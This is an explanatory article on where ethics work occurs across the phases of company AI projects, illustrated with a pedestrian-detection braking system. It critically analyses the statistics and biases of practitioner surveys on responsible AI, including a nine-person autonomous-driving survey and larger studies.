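# Where ethics work happens in company AI projects, from design to monitoring

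## The phases of an AI project and what counts as ethics work

In a company that builds AI systems, ethics work is any attempt to find, weigh, reduce or record the harm or unfairness a system might cause. Companies usually call it responsible AI, a name that also covers the roles, rules and tools that support the work. Some of it happens before anyone writes code, when managers decide whether to build the system, and some happens long after release, when users complain. In between, engineers make many choices about data and tests that look purely technical but affect who gets hurt when the system fails.

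Most current AI systems use machine learning. Engineers collect examples instead of writing rules for the system to follow, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) points out that code, data and model jointly determine how such a system behaves, and that its performance can fall after release even if none of the three changes, because the world no longer matches the training data. The cause of a harmful result can therefore lie in almost any part of the project.

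### Seven phases, or nine

The lifecycle of an AI system is the sequence of phases it passes through, from the first idea to use and retirement. Researchers divide it in different ways. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, divided it into seven phases. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) used that division to sort ethics tools in *From What to How*, and Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) adapted it in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* for a small survey of practitioners (people who work on AI systems) in autonomous-driving companies. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) use nine phases in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*.

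| Phase in the driving survey | What happens | Nearest phases in Kuehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The company defines a problem and proposes AI as the answer | Value proposition |
| Design | The team turns the business case into requirements for engineers | Problem formulation |
| Training | The team obtains data to train and test the model | Data collection, data processing |
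| Building | Engineers build the application, including its model | Statistical modelling |
| Testing | The team tests the system | Testing, validation |
| Deployment | The system goes live | Deployment |
| Monitoring | The team tracks how the system performs and responds to problems | Monitoring |

The match is approximate, and weakest for "training". Morley and colleagues called this phase "training and test data procurement", and the ethics items that Hladikova and colleagues list under it mostly concern data: privacy, proper description of datasets, and stereotypes in the examples. An engineer would more likely take "training" to mean fitting the model, which the table puts under building. Feedback on the ethics tool that accompanied the survey included a suggestion to merge the two phases. "Testing" also combines two activities that Kuehnert and colleagues separate. They use "testing"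 for checking that the software runs correctly and "validation" for judging whether its performance, including fairness, is good enough for release.

"Development" is a more confusing term because sources use it for different phases. In the seven-phase list, it is the early business case. In *AI Asset Management for Manufacturing (AIM4M)* (2025), a process model for factories, it is the technical construction that begins only after managers have approved a project. In Burr and Leslie's *Ethical Assurance* (2021), model development runs from cleaning the data to reporting on the finished model. The UK Ministry of Justice (MoJ) defines the phase similarly, and its *Development Phase Booklet* includes model testing and validation. Hladikova and colleagues themselves, when they list the phases of Morley's scheme, print "Development" where the original has "Deployment". So an engineer who reports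 that ethics rarely comes up "in development" may mean a few early meetings about the business case or a year of coding.

Projects also go backwards. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019), a study of teams at Microsoft, calls the work "highly non-linear". If engineers find that real-world data differ from the training data, they may collect more and run the whole sequence again, and what they learn in evaluation or monitoring can send them back to any earlier phase. The study's questionnaire, Microsoft Research's *Software Engineering and AI*, warned respondents that people often do the listed activities together, "with frequent backtracking and iterations". *Co-Producing AI* (2025) notes that teams starting from a model someone else has trained have further loops for adapting it. Alenezi describes three loops, for code, data and model, each running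 at its own speed, with maintenance as the permanent state of the project. A phase is therefore a kind of activity that a team may return to several times, rather than a fixed period in the schedule.

### Ethics work and the people who do it

Under the definition at the start, an activity counts as ethics work because of its purpose, whatever the company calls it, so the category is wide. Acosta, Danks and colleagues advised the car industry on the ethics of autonomous vehicles, and their advice covered human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. An engineer who measures braking distances in the rain is doing ethics work by this standard, though she would probably call it safety engineering and might say in a survey that she never deals with ethics.

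The same task can count as ethics work in one product but not in another. Improving the overall accuracy of a film recommender is ordinary engineering, but improving the accuracy of a system that brakes for pedestrians is also ethics work, because an error can kill someone.

Several groups share the work. The product team (the engineers, designers and managers who build a system and are responsible for delivering it) makes most of the day-to-day choices. Ethics specialists, whose formal job is ethics work and who are usually outside the product team, advise and review. Legal and compliance staff check the system against the law and company rules. Testers look for failures and may also do fairness testing, which checks whether errors affect some groups of people more than others. User researchers talk to the people who will use the system or be affected by it.

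Kuehnert and colleagues instead place compliance experts and user-experience designers among the "designers" and testing experts and auditors among the "deployers", with no separate row for ethics specialists. They concede that the boundaries are fluid, since developers often help formulate the problem and validate the result. A study that interviews only ethics specialists, or only programmers, will miss part of a company's ethics work.

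### One system through all seven phases

Suppose a company wants to sell a camera system that detects pedestrians and brakes the car. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a similar system, a demonstrator called SMIRK that combines a camera with a radar or laser sensor.

In the development phase, the company decides where drivers will use the system. SMIRK's engineers limited theirs to speeds of up to 70 km/h with no surrounding traffic. They chose these easy conditions so that they could complete a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A commercial product would have to handle many more conditions, and each one added, such as night, rain or the street outside a school, creates work for every later phase.

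During design, the team has to decide which error matters more. A detector can miss a pedestrian or brake for a shadow, and making it more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. Braking for a shadow can cause a rear-end collision if another car is following. How much that risk matters depends on the earlier decision about where the system will operate, and SMIRK is permitted only on roads with no car behind. Its engineers still guarded against false alarms. The car brakes only when the sensor registers an imminent collision and the model classifies the object as a pedestrian with enough confidence, and a further filter rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

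That filter connects the design to the next decision, which is who appears in the data. If the training images include nobody in a wheelchair, the filter may discard the very image that should have stopped the car. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors for fairness and found comparable average miss rates for women and men and for people with dark and light skin, but a miss rate 20.14% higher for children than for adults. Children tend to take up less of the image, as do the pedestrians the detectors miss, so adding more pictures of children might not close the gap on its own. The team may also inherit someone else's choices. Amershi and colleagues give pedestrian detection as a case where engineers train first on a general collection of images and then on specialised ones.

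During building, the engineers might have to choose the resolution at which the model processes each image. Lower resolution makes the system faster, so the car brakes sooner, but it first removes detail from small figures, such as children. Burr and Leslie observe that by this phase, the team's resources and its earlier framing of the problem heavily constrain which models are still available.

Testing requires a decision about what result is good enough. Alenezi writes such a requirement as a test dataset $D_{\text{eval}}$, a list of measures $m_j$ and a threshold $\tau_j$ for each measure. A system with behaviour $B$ passes if

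$$m_j(B, D_{\text{eval}}) \le \tau_j \quad \text{for every } j.$$

(For measures where higher is better, the inequality is reversed.) Whether a system passes depends on which measures the team chose when it wrote the requirements. Suppose the only requirement is that the system miss at most 10% of pedestrians, and the test set has 9,500 adults and 500 children. The system misses 760 adults (8%) and 140 children (28%). That is 900 of 10,000 pedestrians, or 9%, so it passes. If the team had also required that the system miss at most 10% of children, the same system would fail.

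Which measures are meaningful depends on the data. If the test set contains only ten children, a system that misses one child in five on average has about a 38% chance of missing at most one of them and so passing the 10% limit. A team that notices this during testing can fix it only by going back to get more data.

At deployment the company decides which places and drivers get the system. A worksheet for *The 3D Model of Ethical AI Practice* includes the question of where the team collected its training data and in which contexts it can legitimately rely on them. If the team filmed all its data in one sunny city, it can restrict sales to similar places or return to data collection. If it releases the system more widely anyway, people in places unlike that city bear the risk.

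The last question is who watches for failures. Drivers complain about needless braking, but a pedestrian who jumps out of the way of a car that failed to brake will probably never contact the manufacturer. The company will have no record of the failure unless its engineers designed the car to store one, which raises a privacy question about filming people in the street. Burr and Leslie advise teams to set monitoring thresholds during project planning and revise them as results come in.

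### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about ethics work in companies comes from self-reports, direct observation, counts of tools and papers, and the companies' own statements. These kinds of evidence are easy to mix up because each can lead to a claim like "companies do little ethics work in phase X".

Self-reports are answers to surveys and interviews. They show what practitioners remember, what they consider important and what they are willing to call ethics, and they can cover many companies at little expense. They cannot confirm that the work took place. People interested in ethics may also be more likely to reply, which is a serious concern for the driving survey because it drew nine responses. Amershi and colleagues write of "observing software teams", but their large and useful body of data consists of self-reports, from 14 interviews and a questionnaire that 551 of 4,195 invited employees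 answered.

Observation in the strict sense means that a researcher works alongside a team, follows its meetings or inspects its records. It can catch things that nobody would think to report, such as a concern that someone raises and the group drops. But it covers only a small number of teams, and the researcher's presence may change what they do. For the doctoral thesis *this is a drill* (2025), the researcher ran staged "data ethics emergency drills" with three industry data teams. Sessions like these can show how a team argues about ethics when prompted, but they reveal much less about whether it would do so unprompted.

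In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal kind of inspection. Assessors interview the people around a system and examine its data, models and test results. They come from outside the project team because insiders have a conflict of interest. Kim and colleagues separate evidence about the process from evidence about outcomes, and do not try to prove that a better process causes better outcomes. Even a perfect record of ethics work in all seven phases would not show whether the finished system harms fewer people.

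Counts of tools and papers show where researchers and tool makers have put their effort. Kuehnert and colleagues classified 226 tools by the phase each one addresses, which can differ from the phase in which people use it. For example, they classified model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose and performance, under statistical modelling, though users may read them after deployment. A tool's existence also doesn't mean that a company has adopted it. Morley and colleagues cite interviews at five companies where developers knew that ethics could matter but seemed to get no tools or methods for it from their employers.

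Company statements include published principles, progress reports and descriptions of internal review. They are good evidence of what a company has promised, and outsiders can use them to hold it to those promises. But the company chooses what to publish. Morley and colleagues use the term "ethics bluewashing" for misleading claims or superficial measures that make a company look more ethical than it is. A company can describe its own review process, but evidence of how often reviews have delayed or changed a product usually has to come from interviews or from someone with access to the records.

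## How often autonomous-driving teams report ethics work at each phase

In January 2024, Hladikova and colleagues emailed a survey to 40 autonomous-driving companies, and nine people replied. They had built an online guide to AI ethics, arranged by phase, and mainly wanted to know whether people in the industry could relate to it. They also asked how often ethics came up in each phase of the respondents' own projects.

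Five of the nine were software developers, three worked in research and development, and one was a product manager. Two had up to three years of experience, three had three to seven, three had eight to fifteen, and one had more than fifteen. On average, they rated their own knowledge at 62 out of 100 for ethics, 60 for AI ethics and 63 for the ethics of autonomous vehicles. Six somewhat agreed that AI ethics helps their team make better decisions, and the other three were neutral. Four somewhat agreed that researchers in the field "live in an ivory tower isolated from practice".

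Their answers for the seven phases were as follows.

| Phase | Never | Sometimes | About half the time | Most of the time | Always | Most of the time or always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Design | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Training | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Building | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Testing | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Deployment | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
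| Monitoring | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Hladikova and colleagues conclude that ethics "comes up more often in the later phases". This fits the median answers, which are "sometimes" for development, "about half the time" for design, training and building, and "most of the time" for the last three phases.

The rise is uneven, though. Design and monitoring each drew two "always" answers, more than any other phase. Only training and building, in the middle of the project, drew any "never" answers. If "never" counts as 1 point and "always" as 5, design totals 29 points and deployment 30, so design, an early phase, would tie with deployment, a late one, if one respondent had rated it one step higher. This scoring assumes that the steps between the answers are equal, which nobody has checked. The order of the middle phases also depends on which answers are counted. Building has the second-lowest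 number of people who said "most of the time" or "always", but seven people put it at "about half the time" or higher, the same as testing and one more than deployment. Development comes last and monitoring first on all of these counts.

Hladikova and colleagues report that only seven of the nine responses were complete, but the answers for each phase add up to nine. The missing answers must be to other questions, such as the one about adopting the guide, which has only six recorded answers.

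### What nine answers can show

Suppose for the moment that the nine were a random sample of practitioners in the industry. One of them, or 11%, said that ethics comes up most of the time or always in development. The true share in the industry could be very different, and a confidence interval gives the range of shares that fit the result reasonably well. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the share $p$ at which a sample of nine would contain one or more such people only 2.5% of the time:

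$$1-(1-p)^9 = 0.025, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.003.$$

The upper end is about 48%, the share at which a sample would contain one or no such answers only 2.5% of the time. The interval for development therefore runs from 0.3% to 48%. For monitoring, where six of nine gave such an answer, it runs from 30% to 93%.

These intervals overlap, but that does not settle whether the two phases differ, because the same people answered for both. It is better to compare each person's answer for development with the same person's answer for monitoring. The McNemar test does this, using only the people whose answers fall on different sides of the line. Let $a$ be the number of people who said "most of the time" or "always" for both phases, $b$ the number who said so only for monitoring, and $c$ the number who said so only for development. Then

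$$a+b=6, \qquad a+c=1.$$

Since $a$ can only be 0 or 1, either five people favoured monitoring and none favoured development, or six favoured monitoring and one favoured development.

If there were no real difference between the phases, each of these people would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a tossed coin. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least this lopsided in either direction:

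$$p_{5:0} = 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625, \qquad p_{6:1} = 2\cdot\frac{1+7}{2^7} = 0.125.$$

Both are above 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a result statistically significant.

The exact test is strict, however. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often different versions of the test give false positives. With 10 to 30 pairs and a nominal limit of 5%, the exact version's false positive rate averaged only about 0.9%. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. For the driving survey, this gives 0.031 if the split was five to none and 0.070 if it was six to one. So whether the biggest gap in the table is significant depends on the choice of test and on one person's unpublished answers.

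The comparison also depends on the cutoff. Four people put development at "about half the time" or higher, and eight put monitoring there. Among those who reached the cutoff for only one phase, the split must be four to none or five to one in favor of monitoring, with exact p-values of 0.125 and 0.22.

Using all five answer options might show a clearer difference. A sign test compares how many people gave a higher answer for monitoring than for development with how many gave a lower one. The published totals are consistent with results ranging from eight people answering higher and one the same (p = 0.008) to six answering higher, two lower and one the same (p = 0.29). Hladikova and colleagues could settle this from the paired answers, but they published only the totals for each phase.

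Singling out development and monitoring is also a problem because seven phases make 21 possible pairs, and the largest of 21 gaps will often look impressive by chance. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 21, which gives 0.0024. A sign test on nine people cannot give a p-value that small, because even if all nine had moved in the same direction, the result would be $2(1/2)^9 = 0.0039$.

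"Most of the time" or "always" makes up 9 of 36 answers for the first four phases and 16 of 27 for the last three. A chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.006, but it treats the 63 answers as independent when they came from only nine people. A fairer test would compare each person's average answer for the early phases with their average for the late ones. The published totals are compatible with all nine people scoring the late phases higher, which would be fairly strong evidence of a trend among people like them, but they are also compatible with a much more mixed picture.

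A sample of nine people is far too small to reliably detect the smaller gaps between phases. Design and deployment differ by two people, or 22 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues calculated that the mid-p test needs about 43 pairs, averaged over a range of scenarios, for an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point difference.

### Who replied

The nine respondents were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest. At least 31 of the 40 companies did not reply. Hladikova and colleagues do not say how many companies the nine worked for. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), an interview study of data sharing in the same industry, states that all its participants worked for different companies. Colleagues share procedures, so if four of the nine worked at a company with a weekly incident review, their four high answers for monitoring would all describe the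 same review.

Hladikova and colleagues acknowledge that selection may have biased their sample. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) recounts survey researchers' long-standing argument that people are more likely to take part when the topic interests them. The theory behind *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* implies that refusals distort the results when the topic affects who agrees to answer. People who answered an email about AI ethics may also notice ethical questions that their colleagues would consider engineering questions.

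This bias probably raised the answers for every phase. It less clearly explains the difference between phases, since someone who sees ethics everywhere should report it in development as well as in monitoring. The respondents' jobs are a bigger concern for the pattern across phases. Eight of the nine worked in software or research and development. A software developer may never attend the meetings where managers decide which product to build, and so may hear little about ethics there even if the managers discuss it at length. Product managers and lawyers might have given very different answers for the first row.

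### What the answers refer to

The paper does not reproduce the wording of the question, so several rows are open to interpretation. "Development" is the most ambiguous, since respondents could have taken it to mean either the business case or coding. The totals for "development" and "building" differ enough that at least four of the nine respondents must have answered differently for the two, which is some evidence that respondents did not simply treat them as synonyms. Those four may still have taken "development" to mean something other than the business case, such as early research. If several respondents did take it to mean coding, the "development" row, the lowest in the table, is not evidence that companies neglect ethics when they choose a problem.

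The answer options are vague too. "Most of the time" could refer to most projects, most meetings or most working days. *The choice of response alternatives in COVID-19 social science surveys* describes British research in which people from social classes that watched more television also took the same vague expressions to mean more hours. This is partly because people judge an amount against what they think is normal. Comparing each person's answers across phases removes only some of this problem, because a person can have different ideas of normal for different phases. An engineer who expects constant talk of risk during testing might call two discussions a week "sometimes" in that phase but "most of the time" during design.

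It is unclear how many respondents had a released product in mind when they answered about monitoring. In February 2024, 38 companies had permits to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver in California, six to test without one, and only three to deploy them, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' statement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024). Hladikova and colleagues surveyed companies across the United States, so the California figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that many people in the industry were monitoring test cars, if they were monitoring anything. California required companies to report every year when and why their test vehicles had left autonomous mode, and an engineer who reviewed those events could reasonably have counted the work as testing or as monitoring.

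The survey's timing may also have affected the answers. Shortly before it, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet. The accident caused a public outcry, and Cruise halted operations nationwide, as Reuters' *Driverless cars covered 5x more test miles in California in 2023* (2024) recounts. People in the industry may therefore have associated ethics with failures on the road more than they would have a year earlier.

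The industry has also changed since then. By September 2026, Alphabet's Waymo was running driverless taxis in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California, the number of companies with permits to test with a safety driver had fallen to 26 by October 2026, and four companies were allowed to deploy in November (California DMV, 2026). More practitioners now have a real service to monitor, so a repeat of the survey could find a higher figure in that row, or a lower one if the work has become routine and people no longer call it ethics.

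### How far the conclusions hold

The conclusion that ethics comes up more often in later phases fairly describes the nine respondents, with design as a partial exception. The survey only weakly supports extending it to the industry. The broader claim is still plausible, because engineers who treat ethics as part of safety may encounter it mostly in test results and incident reports.

Even a firm result would measure only how often ethics comes up, not how much harm the work prevents. Monitoring continues for as long as a car is on the road, while a company may settle its business case in a few meetings. If the company decided in one of those meetings to keep its cars off streets near schools when classes end, that could prevent more harm than a year of incident reviews. A team could also discuss ethics in every monitoring meeting because it ignored a problem during design and now has to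 handle complaints.

Hladikova and colleagues also conclude that their results agree with earlier studies, in which practitioners recognised the importance of AI ethics but did not take account of it in their work. Their own table does not fit this conclusion well, since only 3 of the 63 answers are "never" and 44 are "about half the time" or higher. Both could be true if teams often discuss ethics but change nothing as a result, which is quite possible. But the published results do not cover what the teams did after someone raised a concern, so the claim that they failed to act rests on the earlier studies.

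## What larger surveys show about who does ethics work and how often

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) ran a much larger survey, which sorted people by job instead of asking them about phases. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* reports answers collected in August and September 2024 from 414 people in 43 countries, 307 of whom had professional experience of developing AI. Two-thirds came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and the rest from LinkedIn, Reddit, Kaggle and similar sites. The researchers told participants the survey was about AI practices and deliberately did not mention ethics, so people with a special interest in ethics had less reason to sign up than they did for the driving survey.

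About 24% of the experienced participants said they always consider AI ethics principles in their work, about 45% said often, 10% rarely and 2% never. The exact percentages fit a total of 301 people, which is the experienced group without the six whose jobs matched none of the survey's categories. In a random sample of that size, the combined 68.4% for "always" and "often" would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Chance is therefore a much smaller problem here than with nine respondents, and the main uncertainty is what people meant by considering principles. A revised version of the paper keeps these figures and adds statistical models of what predicts people's answers.

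### Role as a rough guide to phase

Baldwin and colleagues based their job categories loosely on the order of software development, which allows a rough comparison between phases. The last column below, which is not from their paper, roughly matches their categories to the seven phases of the driving survey.

| Job category | Experienced people | Consider principles at least occasionally | Nearest phases |
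|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysts, product managers | 39 | 75% | Development, design |
| Developers, software architects, data scientists | 142 | 85.4% | Design, training, building |
| Quality-assurance engineers, IT maintenance | 20 | 92.3% | Testing, monitoring |
| AI managers, executives | 62 | 91.5% | All |
| Security and privacy experts | 13 | 91.7% | Several |
| AI researchers, ethicists | 25 | 90% | Varies |

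The shares in the first three rows rise from the early phases to the late ones, as the answers in the driving survey did. But the groups at either end are small, and not everyone in them answered. The testers' 92.3% doesn't match any whole number of people out of 20, but it does match 12 out of 13, so seven testers are probably missing from that figure. If one more of the thirteen had said "rarely", the share would have fallen to 84.6%, just below the developers' share. The 75% for requirements analysts can represent at most 27 people out of 36. Comparing the two groups with Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.25, meaning that if testers and analysts did not really differ, a gap this unusual would still turn up about one time in four.

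Role also seems to be a fairly weak guide to how often people consider ethics. In the revised version's models, it accounts for 15.5% of the variation, so most of the variation is between people in the same kind of job. Familiarity with governance initiatives, such as the EU's AI Act or the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, explains slightly more, at 17.4%. This doesn't show that learning the rules leads people to do ethics work, because people whose jobs already include it probably learn the rules along the way.

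Even if role had a strong effect, it would be hard to infer an effect of phase from it. The quality assurance category combines people who test a system before release with people who maintain it afterwards. Product managers appear both with the requirements analysts and with the managers. A data scientist may clean data one week and check a finished model the next. The question about frequency covered all of a person's work, so a tester who said "often" could have been thinking of an early meeting about requirements. The people in each row also work at different companies, so a difference between rows may be a difference between employers. The driving survey avoided this problem by asking the same people about every phase.

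### What people in each role say they do

Baldwin and colleagues also asked each role its own questions, which drew more concrete answers. Of 34 requirements analysts, 19 said they always or often include ethics principles in requirements documents, seven said sometimes, and eight said rarely or never. Twenty thought ethics requirements improve a project's results, while ten thought they get in the way. Baldwin and colleagues describe requirements analysts as more proactive than most other roles in building ethics guidelines into documents, although they are also the role with the lowest share of people who consider principles at all. Both findings can be true if some analysts regularly include principles and a sizeable minority hardly ever do.

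Developers and testers chose from different lists of methods for dealing with bias. The percentages fit about 138 developers and 15 testers.

| Role | Method | Share who use it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Evaluate the model's results | 60% |
| Developers | Include diverse and representative training data | 49% |
| Developers | Run regular audits and tests | 44% |
| Developers | Clean the data regularly | 43% |
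| Developers | Build fairness constraints into the model | 33% |
| Developers | Use algorithms designed to take account of bias | 28% |
| Developers | Adjust the model's decision boundaries | 25% |
| Testers | Test results for vulnerable groups | 67% |
| Testers | Test with diverse groups of users | 60% |
| Testers | Check that fairness constraints work correctly | 20% |

Developers report checking a model's results more than twice as often as they report adjusting its decision boundaries. Looking at vulnerable groups is the testers' most common method but one of the developers' least common. If this is also true within a single company, the team may not learn until testing that its system fails children or wheelchair users. The survey cannot confirm this, because the developers and testers who answered were not colleagues.

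Timing is a problem with privacy too. Some testers said they carry out privacy impact assessments during testing, although these should normally come before a team plans its data collection.

Of 60 managers asked about their companies, 36 reported ethics training, 36 reported guidelines, 33 reported an ethics committee and 31 reported regular audits of AI systems for ethics compliance. Managers outside North America and Europe were much more likely to report audits. 86.7% of them did, which fits 13 people out of 15. That would leave 18 of about 45 managers in North America and Europe, or 40%.

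It is also unclear what counts as an audit or an assessment. Of 107 developers, 64.5% said their company assesses ethics-related risks and impacts. When Baldwin and colleagues asked for details, one answered "Peer reviews" and another described the security team's regular compliance checks. Both activities can uncover ethical problems, but a company could do both regularly without considering whom its system might harm.

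A survey asked 61 managers who is responsible for making sure that the company follows ethics principles, and let them choose more than one answer. Of these, 39 named the AI development team, 39 named upper management, 26 named an ethics committee, and 26 named the legal and compliance staff. By the managers' account, ethics work belongs to the development team more often than to specialists.

The three ethicists in the experienced group said they evaluate systems for ethical dilemmas at a project milestone or after an incident. None chose "continuously" or "prior to deploying an AI system". This is one of the few answers in the survey directly about timing, but the sample is too small to represent ethicists in general.

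### The earlier Finnish studies

Five years earlier, a Finnish research group (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) got very different answers when it interviewed six people at five companies for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*. One was an AI development lead at a vehicle company with more than 25,000 employees. All six agreed that ethics was useful to their organisation, but they all said no when asked, "do your AI development practices take into account ethics, and if yes, how?"

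Yet all six described work that fits the definition of ethics work used here. Because people understand the word "ethics" differently, most of the questions avoided it and covered practical matters such as documentation and unexpected behaviour. The development lead at a healthcare company had removed functions from a system to make its behaviour more predictable. The lead at the vehicle company studied the training and test data, validated the models and aimed to build a system that does less harm than humans in the same situation. Another respondent used the system only in confined spaces.

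Some of this work was limited. All five companies worried about whether their developers could understand the systems, but only three had taken clear action. One respondent's plan for handling a serious mistake was mostly to be willing to react and apologise. Vakkuri and colleagues took the six "no" answers to mean that the companies had no clear tools or methods for ethics, which doesn't mean they did no ethics work. The healthcare respondent thought strict regulation made the team think about ethics less, because the rules had already settled many of the questions.

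The group followed the interviews with a survey. *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 249 people at 211 software companies (111 Finnish, 53 American). Only 106 of the companies developed AI. Their answers were so similar to those of the other companies that the researchers reported them all together and concluded that, in ethics, companies were treating AI as just another software feature.

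Of the companies surveyed, 48% had a fallback plan for irregular behaviour, and 34% had already had problems with unexpected behaviour. In 43% of companies, people said they could trace development decisions back to individuals. Among those who answered the question about documentation, 26% said it was scarce or nonexistent. When asked about legal liability, 39% of respondents gave no answer or said "I don't know".

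These results describe practice before the current wave of AI regulation, but they can't be used as a baseline for the 2024 figures. The Finnish group did not publish how often people considered ethics, left fairness out of the survey, and did not break the answers down by project phase.

### From individual effort to formal roles

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives a better view of what has changed since then. It reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. The search ran until August 2025, and the earliest qualifying study was from 2019. Two of the researchers recorded each paper's methods and findings, and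 the team grouped these into themes.

Interviews are the main source of evidence, used in 106 of the studies, compared with 28 for surveys and 26 for workshops. The studies also draw their participants from a narrow part of the world. Deng and colleagues count only nine papers with participants from Asia, and they give conflicting figures for the share of papers with participants from the United States, about 80% in one passage and 38% in another.

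Their main finding about change is that ethics work has moved from improvised efforts by individuals towards formal roles and procedures, though the move is incomplete. They trace this shift through three kinds of work. In the earlier studies, many participants had never done fairness testing. Those who had were often acting on their own initiative or responding to a public scandal, and one study reported that developers found biases "by happenstance". Studies from 2023 onwards describe in-house procedures for fairness testing, and some from 2024 and 2025 describe teams that look for possible bias while still defining the problem.

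The second kind of work is making models' decisions understandable. Practitioners used to invent their own ways of doing this, but some companies now set explicit goals for it. The third is documentation, which was often missing or piecemeal in the early studies. In a few recent studies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. Companies have also created jobs such as responsible AI engineer and AI ethics specialist, although the review also finds that staff and time are still short.

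The change is probably real, but its size is hard to judge because the early and late studies mostly interviewed different people at different companies. Researchers can now interview the ethics specialists that companies employ, who will naturally describe more formal procedures than ordinary developers did in 2019. One of the recent studies that reported established fairness testing had interviewed specialists in AI fairness. A study by Vaast, which Deng and colleagues describe, avoids part of this problem because it returned in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020. These practitioners saw a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but weaker evidence that teams changed what they do.

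### Why a survey finds frequent ethics work and interviews find little

Some of the difference between six "no" answers in 2019 and 68.4% "always" or "often" in 2024 may reflect this change. But the two questions would probably have produced different answers even in the same year. The Finnish question was about methods in a company's development practices, while Baldwin and colleagues asked how often a person considers principles. An engineer who thinks carefully about harm but follows no set procedure could honestly answer "no" to the first and "often" to the second.

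The 211-company survey asked the same people both rating-scale and open questions. Vakkuri and colleagues report that the open answers showed weaker practice than the ratings suggested. For example, many companies that claimed they could trace decisions described working practices that made the researchers doubt it. The article covers only the rating questions in full, so readers cannot check how large the difference was. Still, the difference suggests that people present their work more favourably when they rate it on a scale than when they describe what they do.

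Privacy is another likely reason for the high figures. Baldwin and colleagues listed nine principles, ranging from data protection to democracy and the rule of law, and participants knew data protection best and applied it most. Testers and security experts were the most likely to consider principles at least occasionally, but they paid less attention than other roles to most principles apart from data protection. When asked how they protect privacy during testing, 80% of the testers chose a secure testing environment. Using one is ethics work, but a tester who does so every day may never check whether a system fails more often for children. Routine data security could therefore partly explain why the testing phase appears to lead.

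Other surveys also show that practitioners prioritize privacy. Pant, Hoda and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners for *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2023) and found that privacy and security was the principle most of them knew about. Workplace rules and policies were the main reason they knew about AI ethics. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, and privacy came first in all four.

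Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, is harder to assess. Baldwin and colleagues acknowledge that it may have affected their results. It may have inflated the survey's figures, but it cannot easily explain why the interviews found so little, because people usually feel this pressure more strongly in front of an interviewer than on an anonymous form. Anonymity also allowed some frankness. One AI researcher wrote, about the ethics statements in research papers, "Honestly I lie and alway repeat the same 2 sentences".

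Recruitment also matters. The 2019 interviewees were mostly data scientists and technical leads at companies the researchers could identify. Prolific cannot select people by role, so Baldwin and colleagues relied on participants to describe their own jobs. They removed 25 duplicate responses from the online forums and 24 responses that looked AI-generated, and acknowledge that they may have missed others. "Experience developing AI" also covers a wide range of work. About 43% of the experienced group used models from providers such as OpenAI or Anthropic in their products or development. People who build on someone else's model may never have to decide who appears in the training data.

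Direct observation could check these self-reports, but it is rare in this research. Only three of the 161 studies in the review used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people while they work.

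## Choosing the problem, setting requirements and designing the system

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), one of the few studies to observe a company's AI team directly, examines how a team starts a project by turning a business goal into something a model can predict. One of the researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company for six months in 2017, taking more than 400 pages of notes and holding over 50 interviews. After that first step, a team writes requirements (what the system must and must not do) and designs a system to meet them. Each step involves choices about who benefits and who might come to harm, and at any point the team can decide not to build the system.

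### From a business goal to a prediction

The company owned a business that Passi and Barocas call CarCorp. CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers. Its project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff had different ideas about what made a lead good, but agreed that a good lead should bring the dealer business. They therefore set out to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each person.

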